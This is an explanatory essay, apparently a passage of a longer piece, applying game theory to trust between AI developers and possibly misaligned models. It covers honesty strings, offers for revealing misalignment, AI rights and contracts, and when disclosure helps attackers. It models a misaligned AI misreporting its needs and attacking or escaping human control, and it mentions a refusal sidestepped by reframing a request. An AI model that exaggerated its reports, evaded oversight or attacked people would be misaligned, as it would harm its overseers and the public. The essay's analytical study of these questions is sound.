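With a bias of 5 points, *b* is 1/20, so at most three messages are possible. "Low" covers 0 to 13, "middle" covers 13 to 47 and "high" covers 47 to 100, and the developer grants about 7, 30 or 73. A model whose true number is 40 would like to have 45. It truthfully sends "middle", because 30 is closer to 45 than 73 is. With a bias of 25 points or more, *b* is at least 1/4 and only one message is possible. The developer learns nothing from it, because the model sends it whatever the true number is.

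"High" is the vaguest message because the model has an incentive to exaggerate in that direction. A developer can therefore learn more from a model's report that it needs close supervision than from a report that it doesn't.

The theorem also allows equilibria with fewer messages, including just one, so two sides that want nearly the same thing can still end up ignoring each other. The example assumes that the developer knows the model's bias, but in practice she may not know how much freedom a model wants, or whether it wants any.

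Talk is easy to believe when both sides want the same thing. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts this with a firm that asks job applicants how good they are. They all say they are good, so the firm has to look for something that takes the applicant effort or money. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) studies a speaker who can send one kind of message freely but is penalized for misreporting in another, much like a company that publishes both advertisements and audited accounts.

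Developers can try to bring a model's interests closer to their own through training, but they can't confirm the result by asking the model. They need a way to check its answers, or to make false answers leave the model worse off.

### What each side can check

People can check a good deal about a model by rerunning it and examining its activations. They can also test methods for making models honest. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods in a range of settings where models write things they believe to be false. Prompts that encourage honesty and additional training on general examples that discourage deception worked best.

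Wang and colleagues compare an ideal method of this kind to a truth serum. Even a perfect method would only make a model report what it believed, and models are often wrong about their own reasons. A method that works on lies researchers know about may also miss lies they haven't discovered.

A model can check very little about people. In *Being honest with AIs*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Lukas Finnveden argues that AI systems have good reason to distrust what they are told because people control much of what the systems see and remember. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), which is written as a policy for an imaginary AI company called MAGMA, lists more obstacles. For example, a model usually can't tell the company's staff from a customer pretending to be staff, and no law forbids people from defrauding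 a model.

| What the listener wants to know | People checking a model | A model checking people |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking? | They usually know which model they are running | It can't easily tell staff from customers |
| Is the described situation real? | They can compare its account with computer records | It sees only what people and its tools show it |
| Will the other side keep a promise? | They can test copies, though the model may notice the test | It may not remember the promise and can't sue |

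A developer might try to prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key. Finnveden doesn't know of any scheme that would let a language model check such a key within its own computations. The model would have to rely on a separate program, and whoever controlled its surroundings could tamper with that program too.

Outside evaluators can help people who would otherwise have to rely on a company's word. A company that wants to sell a model has a reason to call it safe whether or not it is, so its assurances are weak evidence. METR's investigators learned far more about the Hugging Face attack in six days at OpenAI than they could have learned from an announcement, even though they couldn't run the research model.

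Evaluators embedded in a company for months might also notice things that staff wouldn't think to show a visitor, such as a safety test that the company had repeated until the model passed. Their reports would be worth much less if the company could choose what they saw, stop them from publishing or dismiss them after bad news.

Embedded evaluators would do less to help a model believe the company, because the model would know about them only through text. They could still help by publishing a record of whether the company kept its promises to models. That record would probably end up in later models' training data, along with what journalists and former employees wrote about it.

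### Making an offer that a model can believe

A developer might want to offer a model something in return for revealing that it is misaligned. The offer could be computing time to use as it liked, under supervision, or money for a cause it chose. The developer would learn about a danger, and the model could further its goals without conflict with the developer.

Suppose a model would lose 10 by its own standards if it handed over the evidence, because the developer would then retrain it, and would gain 50 from the payment. If the offer is fake, the model loses 10 and gains nothing. It should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 20% likely to be genuine. If developers make nine fake offers for every real one, the chance that an offer is genuine is 10%, so the model should refuse even when the offer is real. If they make three fake offers for every real one, the chance is 25% and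 the model should accept.

Finnveden therefore proposes that developers stop deceiving AI systems about offers like this. They would list the situations in which trust would be especially valuable, and avoid lying in those situations or staging fake versions of them. His list includes paying models to show their full abilities on tests, asking whether they consent to how people use them, and telling a model that a copy of it has already agreed to a deal.

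Developers could still plant false information about how to make weapons, mislead models about security measures and stage opportunities for them to misbehave. Finnveden thinks developers could get most of the benefit without strictly lying, by telling models that some of what they have seen on these subjects is false but not which parts. Experiments that put models in strange situations to see how they behave are a harder case. He considers them too useful to give up, but they give a model reason to suspect that any unusual situation is another experiment.

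His second proposal is an "honesty string", a fixed sequence of characters that developers would use only with true statements. Forethought turns this into a pair of tags that enclose a statement. Only designated staff could use the tags, and the company would remove them from everything its customers typed. Staff would log each use, and a compliance officer would publish a quarterly report. The company would also train models to tell the real tags from close imitations, and would promise not to take advantage of a model that trusted an imitation.

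This gives the company more reason not to lie, because one discovered lie could make the tags useless with later models. But the model also has to believe the policy exists. Forethought suggests including public discussion of the policy in the model's training data, along with the company's internal messages and records of when staff used the tags. The company would promise not to filter out examples of violations. It could fake all this, but faking it convincingly would take a lot of work, and Forethought thinks advanced models might be able to recognise a fake.

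The third proposal is that people later try to compensate a model if it did something that helped them and harmed its own interests, particularly if they had deceived it. Finnveden wants companies to store models and the prompts they received, so that much more capable AI systems could one day work out what people owe those models. This gives a model some reason to cooperate even if it suspects a lie. But the model has to trust a promise that people might not keep for many years, and by then they may be unable to keep it. Forethought's draft offers only a statement of intent, because the details of fair compensation are still unclear.

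Ordinary safety training could undermine all three proposals. Customers sometimes pretend to be a model's developer to get it to do something harmful, so companies have good reason to train models to be sceptical of such claims. If the scepticism spreads too far, a model may reject a genuine offer. Claude Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it concluded that the real internet was a simulation. Forethought's draft would also allow the company to test some models with false statements inside the tags, after training them not to expect the truth there. The company couldn't then use the tags to make those models a believable offer.

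Distrust also makes a model's goals harder to infer. A model that turns down an offer of computing time may not want it, or may not believe the offer. Training the model to believe everything between the tags would remove this ambiguity, but the model would then believe false offers as readily as true ones. A developer could easily exploit it, and its trust would be no evidence that the developer was trustworthy.

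### From a prisoner's dilemma to contracts

A company can abandon its own policy, so some scholars look to the law for a firmer commitment. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that misaligned AI systems of roughly human ability should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They propose these rights to protect people, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

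The game is set under current law, where an AI system is property and its owner may change or delete it at will. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first and people's second.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
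| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace. Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

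The obvious remedy is a right not to be deleted or given new goals, but in Salib and Goldstein's model, this keeps people safe only while they continue to exploit the AI. They represent the right as a law that lets people exploit the AI's work but requires them to treat it somewhat better. If the AI obeys, it gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. It would get only 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. But if people became kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

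This arrangement easily breaks down. Suppose a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, so they would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep honouring a right that requires them to give something up every day, particularly if they expected the AI to become more powerful.

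Trade can make both sides better off. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without enforceable contracts, each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both deliver, but a side that takes what it was promised without delivering its part gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. If a court can make a cheater pay damages, cheating is worth only 2, and both sides do better by delivering.

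The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce contracts to trade vaccines and computing time. An attack may be worth 5,000 and a trade only 3, but a side can win everything only once. The two sides can trade repeatedly, and after 1,667 trades each would have gained more than 5,000.

Property rights would stop an AI's owner from taking whatever the AI earned. The right to sue would stop people from threatening to destroy the AI unless it accepted a bad bargain. Salib and Goldstein would not grant AI systems the right to copy or improve themselves, or the right to comprehensive privacy. They argue that each would make conflict more likely.

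The figure of 1,667 trades holds only if a distant gain is worth as much as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3/0.01 = 300. Trade can be worth more than a successful surprise attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. That could be realistic for patient parties that trade every day, since at a discount of 5% a year, daily trades would add up to about 21,000. But a 1% chance before each trade that the AI's owner will replace it has the same effect as a 1% discount.

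Even if trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to believe that the other will trade. A side that tries to trade gets nothing if the other attacks. If a future of trade is worth 10,000, trying it is worthwhile as long as the other side is more than about 17% likely to do the same. If it is worth 5,001, a side has to be 99.9% sure. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would help provide this confidence, because people would give something up by granting them and so signal that they intend to trade.

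The AI would still have to know that it had the rights. A message telling the AI that it owned a bank account could be another test. Public laws and court records would be harder to fake than a company's promise, because so many people outside the company would write about them. But the AI could rely on them only if its owner didn't control everything it read.

### When people have nothing left to sell

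Contracts protect people only while people have something AI systems want to buy. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but they expect human work to remain valuable for longer than many people think because of comparative advantage. Suppose Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her taxes in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but she should hire Betty because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings.

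An AI could similarly be better than people at everything and still hire them to look after its computers. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, the AI wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is short of computer chips. Using chips to control a maintenance robot would leave fewer for finding primes. People can do the maintenance without using those chips, so it makes sense for the AI to pay them to do it. Even a far more intelligent AI could want more chips, since there are infinitely many primes.

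The argument fails if the AI is short of something people need, such as energy. The AI would then have reason to do the maintenance itself and take the energy people were using. Mohseni's model shows that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a bargain that leaves them as well off as they were before AI.

Trade can also break down early because the two sides expect it to end. If both knew which trade would be the last, each would plan to attack then instead of trading. Each would therefore gain by attacking one trade earlier, and so on back to the first trade. The peaceful outcome in Salib and Goldstein's model requires that nobody know in advance when trade will end. An AI that could forecast when it would stop needing people would weaken that condition.

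Salib and Goldstein suggest tying the AI's rights to duties. An AI could lose its property if it bought weapons or improved its own abilities without supervision. It could also have to report to regulators how it used its computing power. Penalties are possible because the rights give the AI something to lose. The size of a penalty would have to depend on how much the violation helped the AI escape control, since buying weapons might harm nobody at first. People could also try to keep up with the AI by improving their defences and learning skills that complement its own.

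These measures might prolong the period in which trade protects people, but they couldn't control an AI that could already ignore the courts. Salib and Goldstein reply that such an AI could defeat people with or without rights, so granting them would make little difference. They also argue that the worst result of giving rights to a moderately powerful AI is usually to delay a fight that would otherwise start immediately. But they acknowledge that an AI could use its earnings to become too powerful to defeat.

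The value of the delay depends on whether the two sides really started in a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI would have remained under control, or would have preferred peace even without rights, giving it money could create a new danger. If war really was the alternative, the delay would give people time to find a better solution, but it would also give the AI time to prepare.

### When more openness makes things worse

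Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AI because hidden abilities make it harder for the two sides to agree on who would win a war. That is a good reason for openness in bargaining, but openness can also help an attacker. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study an AI that knows more than either a defender or the defender's attacker, and wants to help only the defender.

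Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy. But when a user asked how a coworker might try to make her unhappy, so that she could prepare, it described several tactics. Someone who wanted to upset a coworker could get these tactics by sending the second request.

Mattsson and colleagues prove that the AI can't fully avoid this problem if it can't tell the two users apart. They consider games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and assume that both sides can read the AI's advice. In nearly all such games, knowing the defender's best strategy makes the attacker's best strategy much easier to calculate. Advice that always lets the defender find her best strategy therefore also lets the attacker find his. The AI could give less helpful advice or try to find out who is asking, perhaps with questions that a real victim could answer easily.

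Revealing some information is sometimes better than revealing all or none of it. In one game between a defender and an attacker, the defender gets 1/2 on average whether the AI reveals everything or nothing. She gets 3/4 if it reveals only the facts that help her. The attacker hears those facts too, but he can't do anything about them.

An AI that privately tells the defender the truth can even leave her worse off. In another game, she may guess which of two equally likely facts is true or decline to guess. She loses 10 if she guesses wrong, so without help she declines. The attacker picks whichever of his two moves works best against someone who declines, which leaves her with 3. If an AI can tell her the answer, the attacker expects her to guess correctly and switches to his other move. Guessing correctly is then her best choice, but it gets her only 2. Knowing that she has an informed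 adviser is enough to make the attacker switch, even though he learns nothing about the fact itself.

Public disclosure can do more damage. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The defender's payoff is listed first.

| What the attacker does | If she is strong | If she is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Launches a major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
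| Launches a minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Leaves her alone | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

If the attacker doesn't know which kind of defender he faces, a major attack is worth 0.5 to him on average, a minor attack is worth 1.5, and no attack is worth 1. So he chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

Adding an AI that knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly and wants to help her makes her worse off. If she is strong, the AI proves this and the attacker leaves her alone. If she is weak, the AI says nothing, but the attacker knows that it would have spoken up for a strong defender, so he takes its silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 or −10 with equal probability, an average of −3.5.

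The AI could prevent this by committing in advance never to reveal the defender's strength. But the attacker would have to believe the commitment, and he would have reason to doubt it, because the AI would want to break it whenever she was strong.

Voluntary inspections can be useful because people will grow suspicious of a company that could invite evaluators to confirm its models are safe but refuses. That suspicion puts pressure on the company, which is good for everyone else provided that refusal is a sign of danger and not of a wish to protect trade secrets. If a company had to publish the weak points in its monitoring, a misaligned model could use the report to choose where to attack. The company could instead show those weak points to evaluators privately and publish only their overall verdict.

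The weak defender loses so much partly because she can't make a deal. A major attack leaves her 12 worse off than a minor one but leaves the attacker only 1 better off. If she could pay him 2 to launch only the minor attack, both would be better off, even though he knew she was weak. But she would need to believe that he wouldn't take the payment and launch the major attack anyway.
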